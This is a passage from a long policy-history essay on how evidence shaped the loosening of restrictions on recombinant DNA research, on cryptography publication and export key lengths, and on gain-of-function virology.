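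In a companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) measured how much viral DNA it took to infect a mouse without bacteria carrying it. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus, but a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram, or about 17 million to 170 million copies of the viral genome, was enough to infect. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the dose that infected by injection, stayed uninfected. The study made a negative result from the bacteria more informative, because the researchers knew that the DNA could cause infection if enough reached the right cells.

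The plasmid recombinants infected no mice. The only sign of infectivity came from phages carrying two copies of the polyoma genome, and these were at least 10 million times less infectious than the virus itself. The second copy probably mattered because polyoma DNA is normally a closed circle, which has to be cut open to insert it in a vector. Two copies joined end to end can recombine inside a cell and release a complete circle.

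The results strongly supported the Ascot conclusion, and most people read them that way. A sceptic could fairly add that a phage, which infects only bacteria, had become a possible, though inefficient, route for a mouse virus. The experiment tested only the transfer of a virus, so it could not show whether a gut bacterium making a toxin or a hormone would harm the person carrying it.

Three years had passed since Handler asked for experiments like this, partly because of the restrictions. Work with animal tumour viruses needed a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, and Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that two new ones were still being finished, including a trailer on the NIH campus. Opponents then sued in May 1977 to block the Rowe-Martin study, and the court took until the following March to refuse an injunction. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the rules from Asilomar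 "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", and polyoma is a good example. Researchers still managed to do this risky experiment under containment, so the rules slowed measurement without making it impossible.

### From revision to exemption

NIH's advisory committee began rewriting the Guidelines in January 1977 and published a draft in September. After a two-day hearing in December and further meetings on viruses and plant diseases, NIH published a second proposal in July 1978 and mailed it to more than 2,500 people, of whom 170 replied. The final version took effect in January 1979, two months before *Science* published the polyoma papers. Officials may well have known the results, since NIH's own scientists had done the experiments, but outsiders commenting on the proposal could not have read the papers.

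The revision gave NIH a procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH would publish it at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, the committee would vote, and the director would decide. Fredrickson notes that the new rules even allowed for their own elimination. After that NIH amended them roughly every three months. The larger steps, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot describe them, were these:

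| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Generally lower containment; exemption for the experiments that seemed least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers needed to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for further host cells; simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
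| April 1982 | Simplified rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money; prior review only for certain experiments |

The July 1981 exemption had the largest effect, because about 80 percent of studies used K-12. In April that year, David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell had proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from the group's chair, Susan Gottesman. Her alternative kept the rules binding and became the April 1982 revision.

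Talbot writes that support for the changes came partly from risk experiments that NIH had paid for. But NIH did not propose a systematic plan for such experiments until April 1979, after the first major relaxation, and did not finalize one until September. NIH relaxed the rules based on existing evidence about K-12 and commissioned much of the research afterwards, whereas the usual order would be to plan the research and get the results before changing the rules.

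### Whether the experts asked too narrow a question

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that politics caused much of the loosening that people later credited to evidence. On her account, the meetings of 1976 to 1978 narrowed the discussion from a wide range of possible hazards to the risk of epidemics, on which experts could agree. Much scientific uncertainty remained, so the evidence alone could not have determined how far to relax the rules.

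The original list of worries was longer. Besides the cancer and drug resistance that worried the signatories of the Berg letter, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists plant diseases, immune reactions and harmful proteins among the issues discussed at the time. Rowe had told the February 1976 hearing that the risks were real and that tests should cover toxic products and the movement of DNA from *E. coli* into other cells. A critic in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) pointed out that any organism able to exchange genes with *E. coli* was potentially as dangerous a host. None of these hazards depends on K-12 starting an epidemic. For example, a bacterium that made insulin in a technician's gut could injure that technician without spreading to anyone else.

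Scientists also had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer in the summer of 1977. That March, Fredrickson had told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (1977) that new legislation was needed, and had quoted Joseph Califano, the health secretary, as saying that the potential hazards justified an unusual step. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills, but none reached the floor of either house. Some scientists who had called for the 1974 moratorium now opposed legislation, citing the experts' agreement about K-12. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) complained in general terms that researchers' careers and interests affect how they weigh the risks.

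Still, it was reasonable to start with epidemics, because an epidemic was the outcome that could kill large numbers of people who had never been near a laboratory. But officials then used an answer about epidemics to justify relaxing rules that also protected laboratory workers, and that inference was weak. Talbot's wording, which drops the word "epidemic", shows how easily a limited finding could be stated too broadly.

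Some political pressure worked against relaxation. Califano's staff examined the 1978 draft closely, and environmental groups pressed for more procedure. If all the pressure had favoured the researchers, they would probably have got their revision in 1977.

Later experience is the best reply to Wright's worry about the neglected hazards. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. This evidence is broader than the Falmouth finding, since it bears on toxins and hormones as well as epidemics. Containment might explain the record before 1981, but most of the work has since gone on without the special rules, and the feared disasters still haven't happened. Subtle harms are harder to exclude, because a slight rise in immune disease among technicians, for example, would show up only if someone looked for it.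 Even so, later experience supports the decision to loosen the rules much better than the process behind it, because nobody had that experience in 1978.

### What the delay cost

In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, judges that Asilomar and the committee set the research back by two or three years at most. He gives no calculation, and as a member he had some stake in the answer, but the figure is plausible. The moratorium lasted about seven months and the rules stayed frozen for thirty months, but many experiments went ahead during the freeze. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had used bacteria to make human insulin and growth hormone.

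A two-year delay could still do considerable harm, because delaying a general method can postpone every medicine that depends on it. Walters, Fredrickson and Talbot do not estimate that harm in their accounts.

Walters thinks the strictness of the 1976 rules may have mattered less than the lack of a clear process for revising them. Without one, a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped to start the debate, was complaining that the rules were not loosening quickly enough. Fredrickson agrees that NIH should have included a way to revise them, along with discretion to make minor changes. He says NIH held back because it feared that formal procedures like those of a regulatory agency would make the rules even harder to change.

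The same Guidelines set a precise survival limit for weakened strains, so it is odd that they gave no comparable figure for deciding when researchers no longer needed them. In 1976, NIH could have named a few tests, such as plasmid transfer in human volunteers and the polyoma experiment, set a deadline for running them, and specified which results would lower the containment level.

Under a fixed exit condition of that kind, a rule that depended on the polyoma study's result might have stayed in force indefinitely if the court had blocked the study. The procedure NIH adopted in 1978 avoided this by letting the committee weigh whatever evidence was available, but it also let the committee decide how much was enough, and Wright's objection is strongest on this point. Both problems would have been much smaller if NIH had set a deadline for review, named the tests it expected as evidence, and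 been required to explain any decision made without them.

### Judging the caution by its outcome

The absence of a disaster does not show that the scientists of 1974 and 1975 were wrong to be cautious. Grace distinguishes whether their predictions were correct from whether they were reasonable given what people knew at the time. Writing in 1991, Fredrickson wanted to judge Asilomar without considering either the later absence of harm or the enormous later benefits.

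A harmless outcome is usually weak evidence that the risk was low, and it is weak here. Suppose that in 1975 one expert put the chance of a serious disaster from unrestricted research at 10 percent and another put it at 0.1 percent. The first would have given a harmless outcome a 90 percent chance, and the second 99.9 percent. Someone who initially trusted them equally should favour the second by only about 53 to 47 after seeing no disaster. Yet a 10 percent chance of disaster would have justified extensive containment.

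The findings about K-12 and polyoma are much stronger evidence than the absence of a disaster, because they explain why particular accidents were unlikely. They show that the risk from those experiments was low, but not that Berg and his colleagues should have known this in 1974. Walters's view that nobody then had a firm basis for estimating the harm seems right for tumour viruses, which nobody had yet tested in this way.

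That argument is less convincing for K-12. Some of the feeding data predated the Guidelines, and infection specialists could have explained what it meant. The initial pause was a reasonable response to ignorance, but by 1976 part of that ignorance was avoidable, and researchers worked under rules that reflected it for more than two more years.

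## Cryptography, 1975 to 2000: publication review and limits on key length

The US government worried that foreign governments and criminals might use published research on cryptography to encrypt messages that the National Security Agency (NSA) could then no longer read. The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. The government was not worried about accidents. From the mid-1970s officials tried to control what researchers published, but they mostly failed. In the 1990s the dispute moved to the strength of the encryption that American companies could export, which officials measured by key length, the number of bits in an encryption key.

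### Ciphers outside the government

Encryption scrambles a message mathematically so that only somebody with the right key can unscramble it. In older systems the sender and receiver use the same key, so they must first share it secretly. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data, works this way. IBM's original design had 128-bit keys. The final version, on which the NSA advised, had 56-bit keys, and critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the shorter key clearly weakened DES, but some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened it against an attack that few people then knew about.

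In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid exchanging keys in secret. In public-key cryptography, each user has a pair of related keys, one published and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. Two strangers could now communicate securely over an open line, which was useful for commerce but made eavesdropping harder.

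### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, received a letter warning that the society and researchers who planned to present cryptography papers at a symposium might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. US law treated cryptography as a munition, and the rules covered technical information as well as equipment, so describing a cipher to a foreigner could count as exporting it.

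The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

Hellman asked Stanford's general counsel, John Schwartz, for advice. According to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Schwartz thought that applying the arms rules to cryptography research would be unconstitutional, but warned that only a court could settle the matter. Hellman recalled that the possible penalty was about five years in jail. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. The government took no action.

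Officials had more direct power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device that one of its professors, George Davida, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

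Unlike the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, these orders did not specify what evidence would justify loosening them, so Davida could not try to meet the threshold. No new finding about the danger came out before officials lifted the orders, so publicity probably did more than evidence to end them.

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation that openly publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that the two researchers apply to it for funding instead. The foundation funded both projects, but Adleman's award required him to report any potentially classifiable results and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated its own before Rivest received his grant. MIT considered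 the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

### Voluntary review

According to Wallerstein, the government mainly feared that foreign governments might adopt ciphers the NSA would have difficulty breaking, that they might notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already had, and that publications might expose weaknesses in American codes. The last of these was serious because a single paper could shorten the life of encryption equipment, which stays in service for decades and would take years to replace. Some American machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last through 2030.

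Officials also recognised that too much secrecy could damage national security, because businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications and good encryption would protect them from fraud and sabotage.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making authors submit all cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, but rejected this partly because they could not clearly assess the need for secrecy without security clearances, which they had not sought. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial in which the NSA would invite authors to submit manuscripts when they sent them to journals. The agency would return each manuscript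 promptly, with any proposed changes and as much explanation as it could give. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers would not have to comply, even after an appeal.

Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

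By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security implications in two, and it had settled both cases with everyone involved. In 1996 the National Research Council reported that the review scheme was still running, that the NSA had requested few changes, and that the scheme did not seem to have discouraged academic research in any lasting way. The burden on researchers was therefore low, but the benefit is much harder to judge because outsiders do not know what harm, if any, the changes prevented.

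The NSA complained that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might still be published. A voluntary scheme can't rule that out, but public-key cryptography was such a breakthrough and had already been published.

The scheme may also have worked because cryptography, unlike most sciences, was small enough for one office to read every paper. Wallerstein points out that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the reviewing agency had technical expertise.

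In an interview for *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), a history of early academic cryptography, Inman later indicated that he should have been less concerned about the work. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would instead have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

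The study group had run into the problem that the evidence for restricting cryptography was secret. This problem hardly arose with recombinant DNA, where anyone could read the feeding studies on *E. coli*. In a 1982 article quoted by the National Research Council, Inman called the complaint that the government had not made its case "circular and unreasonable". He wrote that specific details about why information needs protection are usually even more sensitive than the information itself.

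In 1986 the press reported that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about the bombing of a disco in West Berlin. Libya then changed its codes and bought advanced encryption equipment from a Swiss firm. Publishing this evidence of the value of codebreaking had destroyed part of the United States' ability to read Libyan messages.

But Inman's argument gives outsiders no way to tell a good restriction from a bad one. Officials with strong secret evidence would say that they could not reveal it, and so would officials with weak evidence or none, so the public learns very little from their assurance. In practice, the burden of proof falls on researchers who cannot see the evidence they have to rebut.

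In 1993 Congress tried to get around this by requesting an independent study of cryptography policy. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, appointed a committee of 16, of whom 13 received security clearances and classified briefings. Those 13 agreed that the classified details mattered for particular decisions, but that the public could debate the broad policy without them. The committee published its report in 1996 with no classified annex.

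The committee could not be sure that the agencies had shown it everything. It thought they probably had, because several members already knew the agencies' classified work and heard nothing inconsistent with it, and because the agencies had every reason to present their best case. The membership makes the finding more convincing. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the panel leaned heavily towards former government officials, and that many opponents of the government's policy had expected it to side with the administration. (Hellman was also a member, so it was hardly a panel of insiders only.)

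The finding is less useful to a company that is refused an export licence. The National Research Council notes that arms-export law let officials classify their reasons for an individual decision, a feature they wanted to keep. A committee with security clearance can check whether a policy makes sense, but someone would still have to check the individual decisions.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

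Cryptography was part of a wider dispute in the early 1980s about whether American research was helping the Soviet military. Dale Corson, a former Cornell University president, chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on the question. The panel's 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security.

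The Corson report also proposed an evidence threshold. It opposed any restriction on university research unless the technology met all of four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
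- The United States was the only source of it, or other friendly countries that had it controlled it equally well.

This test was demanding, and its last condition is particularly useful because it covers whether the restriction would work. That condition would have been hard to meet for publicly known cryptography, since good mathematicians anywhere had access to the relevant mathematics.

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The directive keeps this research unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, the government must use classification. It may not restrict unclassified research of this kind except as statutes provide.

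NSDD-189 did not specify how much evidence of danger justifies classification. It was valuable because it moved the initial judgment from grantees to officials. A 1982 executive order had required grantees to protect any results they believed needed classifying. Under the directive, an official with the authority to classify had to decide, and if none did, the researcher could generally publish.

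But the directive did not cover privately funded work or commercial products, and its exception for restrictions set by statute left the arms-export law in place. By the 1990s most of the argument was about commercial software.

### A number in place of a judgment

Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 72,000 trillion 56-bit keys, or 65,536 times as many. If a cipher has no design flaw, an attacker's best method is a brute-force search, which means trying the keys one by one. On average, the attacker will find the right key about halfway through.

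Key length was an attractive proxy because officials could check it without predicting who would buy the software or what they would hide with it. The State Department confirmed that a product used an approved cipher by sending the maker test data and a random key, then comparing the encrypted result with the correct answer.

The usual limit on key length in the early 1990s was 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no specific analysis behind this figure and thought it most likely came from a series of political compromises. Like the survival limit for weakened bacteria, it apparently was not based on an estimate of harm. Many observers assumed the limit was set at 40 bits because the NSA could easily break keys of that length.

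Diffie and Landau argue that the 40-bit compromise suited neither companies nor the NSA. They write that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, far too soon for a company guarding its personnel records. (This seems to overstate the computer's speed, since an $83,000 computer needed up to 15 days four years later.) But the same key could be too strong for an agency scanning millions of messages, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few percent of the world's messages had weak encryption, the NSA would have had trouble choosing which ones to keep.

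A fixed limit also loses its meaning as computers improve. If their speed for a given price doubles every 18 months, attackers gain the equivalent of one bit in that time, and a 40-bit key becomes about 40 times cheaper to break in eight years. Officials would have had to raise the limit by two bits every three years just to keep it equally strict. (Numerical limits on AI training have a similar problem.)

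A long key also does not guarantee strong encryption. The National Research Council described a British product that used 56-bit DES but made its keys from passwords of letters and digits, ignoring capitals. Users were advised against passwords shorter than six characters. There are only about 2.2 billion such six-character passwords, so a user who chose one had about 500 times less protection than a 40-bit key gives. Judged by key length alone, this product was far stronger than the exportable American ones.

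Even a perfect measure of a system's strength would not have shown how dangerous it was, because, as Diffie and Landau put it, a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message. The rules partly allowed for this by exempting products made only for banking, whatever their key length.

### From 40 bits to almost any length

Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own licence from the State Department, which mostly followed the NSA's advice. The rules then loosened in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 guide for members of Congress, describes most of the later stages.

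| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software using either of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys, under the Commerce Department's lighter rules |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products for two years, if the maker agreed to develop "key recovery"; any length if the product already had it |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, after one review, except to seven countries that the US considered sponsors of terrorism; any length for some users, such as insurers and health companies |
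| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government users outside those seven countries, after one review; "retail" products to governments too |

The government and the software industry negotiated the 1992 arrangement. It also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that such products used to exchange their 40-bit keys. Public keys have to be longer because factoring a number is much quicker than trying every possible key of the same length.

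In 1996 the government moved nearly all commercial encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department. The change was smaller than it appeared. For other dual-use goods, Commerce had to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere, but the president's order waived that requirement for encryption. Some of the State Department staff also moved to Commerce to run the new system, and the Justice Department gained a vote on policy.

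Exports of 56-bit encryption were conditional on key recovery, in which a third party would hold a spare key that police could obtain with legal authority. The government had tried a version of this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls, but few people wanted one. Two federal agencies would have held its spare keys. Companies saw a use for spare keys to their stored files, in case an employee lost a key, but they had much less reason to want them for phone calls and e-mail. In 1998 the administration dropped key recovery as a condition for 56-bit exports.

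None of the numerical limits came with a condition for lifting it. The law required periodic review of items on the Commerce Department's list but not of those on the munitions list. In its 1996 report, the National Research Council recommended letting companies export 56-bit DES easily and raising the limit periodically as technology improved. The recommendation was sensible, but the council did not specify how large or how frequent the increases should be.

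### Breaking keys in public

In 1995 researchers and activists began to demonstrate how much security these key lengths provided. The National Research Council describes the first two demonstrations in the table, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports some of the later ones.

| Date | Key length | Equipment and cost | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, already in place at French institutions | 8 days |
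| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer at MIT, worth $83,000 | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations at the University of California, Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers, linked over the Internet | About 3 months |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine, costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers | 22 hours 15 minutes |

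In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, decrypted a sample order form containing a fictitious name and address, sent through the exportable version of Netscape's web browser. Doligez noted that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used, so that version's encryption could not keep out amateurs.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built the 1998 machine to show that DES was no longer safe. It could try about 90 billion keys a second, enough to test every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. The Congressional Research Service treats the last two demonstrations as one, dating the 22-hour result to July 1998.

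The result should not have surprised specialists. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman had estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about half a day. In January 1996 seven experts, including Diffie and Rivest, published *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. They calculated that a company department with a budget of $300,000 could find a 56-bit key in 19 days using standard programmable chips, or in about 3 hours using custom ones. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. About 13 of the extra 15 bits offset the increase in computer speed over those 20 years at the usual rate of improvement.

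The EFF machine used custom chips and would have needed four or five days on average to find a key, so the paper overestimated what a small budget could do with such chips. Its estimate was still closer than that of the National Research Council, which judged four months after the paper that DES would probably be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only the best-funded and most motivated organisations could sustain attacks on it. The EFF, a nonprofit, broke DES just over two years later. The council could fairly reply that a machine that takes days to find each key is little threat to an ordinary message, but it had told officials to set the limit at DES just as DES was becoming affordable to break.

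These demonstrations showed that the permitted encryption gave users too little protection, but they did not prove that the limits were wrong. The government wanted exported encryption to be breakable, so a broken key also suggested that the limit was working as intended. A demonstration could persuade officials that they would lose little by allowing a particular key length. This may have contributed to their announcement in September 1998, two months after the EFF's result, that they would lift export limits on 56-bit encryption. But a demonstration could not show that they should give up limits altogether.

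### The case for the limits

The government had serious reasons to restrict encryption. Intelligence agencies learned about foreign threats from intercepted messages, and police used wiretaps against organised crime. Officials knew that strong encryption would eventually spread, but they wanted to delay it while the agencies adapted. The licensing process also let officials learn how new products worked.

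Officials also argued that imperfect controls might help. When critics said that drug traffickers would write their own encryption, officials replied that criminals had kept using telephones through decades of wiretapping because telephones were convenient, and that criminals would also have to communicate with banks and airlines that used ordinary products. On this view, controls on mass-market software could still catch people who could avoid such software but did not bother.

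Diffie and Landau think that officials relied on the law-enforcement argument in public partly because they did not want to discuss foreign interception. Most American interception was aimed at other countries, many of them friendly. Their explanation seems plausible, and it illustrates another problem with secret evidence, which is that the public may not be debating the reasons that matter most to the decision-maker. Even if they are right, it does not follow that wiretaps are useless to the police.

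Much of the disagreement was about e, the term in the simple decision rule for the share of the risk that a restriction removes. If foreign buyers could get equally good encryption elsewhere, e was close to zero. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. A 1999 study from George Washington University found more than 800 products from 35 foreign countries, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption.

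These counts made the controls look less effective than they were. The National Research Council noted that the company had obtained physical copies of fewer than 10 percent of the products in its survey. The Council also found serious flaws in several foreign products just by reading their manuals. More importantly, most of the products were separate security programs, which people had to find, install and remember to use. Foreign companies made very few general products, such as word processors or browsers, with encryption built in. American companies dominated that market, so controls on their products slowed the spread of encryption.

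However, the council also found that major powers used their own ciphers, which were unbreakable in practice, and that few Americans used encryption either, though they faced no legal limit. Indifference probably explained some of what officials credited to the controls. The council concluded that the controls had made a real difference so far but would make less as knowledge spread, and that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It rejected abolishing the controls at once, partly so that the government could see the effect of each relaxation before making another. This is the most convincing position in the debate, although the council's advice on 56-bit keys became outdated.

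The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, even though any key length was legal there. Companies did not want to make and support two versions of each product, and about half their sales were abroad. Netscape offered Americans a stronger version of its browser in shops, but many more people downloaded the 40-bit version because it was easier to get. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 1998 that the policy would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. Much of this was indirect losses, which are hard to estimate, as the wide range suggests.

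### The courts

The rules allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a printed book of encryption code but not a diskette of the same code. In 1996 a federal judge upheld the distinction, saying that courts should leave it to the president to decide whether the spread of encryption harmed the country, because that was a foreign policy question.

Other courts were less deferential. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that requiring him to get a licence to publish it online violated his right to free speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two to one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the panel applied three conditions to any system that requires permission to speak: the delay must have a fixed limit, courts must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must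 go to court and bear the burden of proof. The encryption rules met none of them. Davida's 1978 secrecy order had no end date and no stated means of appeal, so it would have had difficulty meeting these conditions.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. He lost in an Ohio court in 1998, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It sent the case back, noting that the government might have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural". That is a much higher evidence threshold than the one used for the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which the Berg letter openly based on potential harm. But the letter was a request, and courts require more of a government that restricts speech by law.

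Neither case settled the question. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but sent the case back to the original panel after the January 2000 rules came out. Those rules lifted most export restrictions on source code that anyone could obtain without charge, and officials told Bernstein that he could post his program.

### Why the limits ended

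Commerce probably did the most to end the limits. Internet shopping and banking gave millions of people a reason to want encryption, and software companies a reason to lobby. By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, a clear majority but short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Diffie and Landau write that the administration gave in that September to avoid losing control of the rules to Congress, and that Vice President Al Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The bill was further from passing than their account suggests, because two of the five committees that handled it had rewritten it to allow strict controls. But the commercial pressure was real, and it grew in 2000 when the European Union freed exports among its members and close partners.

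The law mattered most for source code, where the government risked losing in the Supreme Court. By then, loosely organized groups of programmers in many countries were writing free software together, which made code exports very hard to police anyway.

Technical evidence seems to have influenced where officials set the limit on key length more than whether they had one. The demonstrations made 40-bit and then 56-bit keys hard to defend to customers, and the National Research Council gave moderates a respectable case for relaxing the limit. The government decided that the restriction's drawbacks outweighed what it still achieved, which is a good reason to stop under the decision rule. It never published a finding that the danger had fallen.

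It is hard for outsiders to tell whether liberalisation did serious harm, since failures to read messages are usually secret. Diffie and Landau, in a later version of their paper, report no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one case, and the attacks came less than two years after the rules changed.

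One harm from the limits became clear only in 2015. To comply with the 1992 arrangement, companies had built "export-grade" modes into their software, with public keys of no more than 512 bits, and many websites and browsers still supported them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone who controlled part of the network could trick a browser and a website into using an export-grade RSA key, then factor it in a few hours for about $100 of rented computing. In May another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of exchanging keys, which initially affected about 8 percent of the million most popular web domains. Both attacks put Americans at risk too, although the export rules had never legally restricted their encryption. Officials in 1992 could hardly have estimated this harm, because it fell mainly on people who no longer had any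 reason to use the weak modes.

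## Gain-of-function virology, 2001 to 2026: what set off each restriction

Research that makes viruses more dangerous risks both accidents, which worried the biologists at Asilomar, and misuse of published results, which worried the NSA. Earlier disputes had mostly involved one risk or the other.

Nearly every new restriction on this work followed an experiment, an accident or a pandemic. Some of these events revealed much more about the danger than others.

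### Mousepox and the seven experiments of concern

Early in 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not seem to infect people, far deadlier. They were trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control plagues of mice, and had given the virus a mouse gene that affects the immune response. The altered virus killed mice of a strain that normally resists mousepox, and about half of the mice they had vaccinated against it.

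This was one result in one virus and one species, but it was alarming because somebody might try the same thing with smallpox. Nobody knew whether it would work in a human virus, and testing it on people would have been unethical. The experiment also showed that capable researchers could fail to foresee a dangerous outcome, which is a problem for any rule that relies on their forecasts.

That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people. The attacks were evidence that a person with access to a pathogen might use it, though the attacker apparently needed no new research result. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), a workshop report, they prompted a study that in 2004 identified seven activities that could make biological weapons easier to develop. The study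 is usually called the Fink report, after its chair, the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink. Its "experiments of concern" were those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change the range of species it infects
- help it evade diagnosis or detection
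- make a biological agent or toxin easier to use as a weapon

Fink's committee wanted experts to discuss seven types of experiment before they went ahead, but did not propose banning them. The evidence threshold was therefore low, and a plan only had to fit one of the types. The mousepox experiment fit the first type, but this was clear only afterwards because the researchers had expected a different result.

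The government responded by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose members could advise on sensitive papers but not block them. In 2005 they supported full publication of research on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. They first advised holding something back in 2011.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid of bird and human flu. NIH had funded both teams, and they had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

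Doctors had confirmed nearly 600 human cases of H5N1 since 2003, and about 60 percent of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower because mild cases often go unnoticed. Almost all the patients had caught the virus from birds, and some virologists doubted that it could ever spread easily between people. The ferret studies were strong evidence against that view, although ferrets are only a proxy for people. The studies made a natural H5N1 pandemic more plausible, which made the research look more useful, but they also left two laboratories holding viruses that might conceivably start a pandemic.

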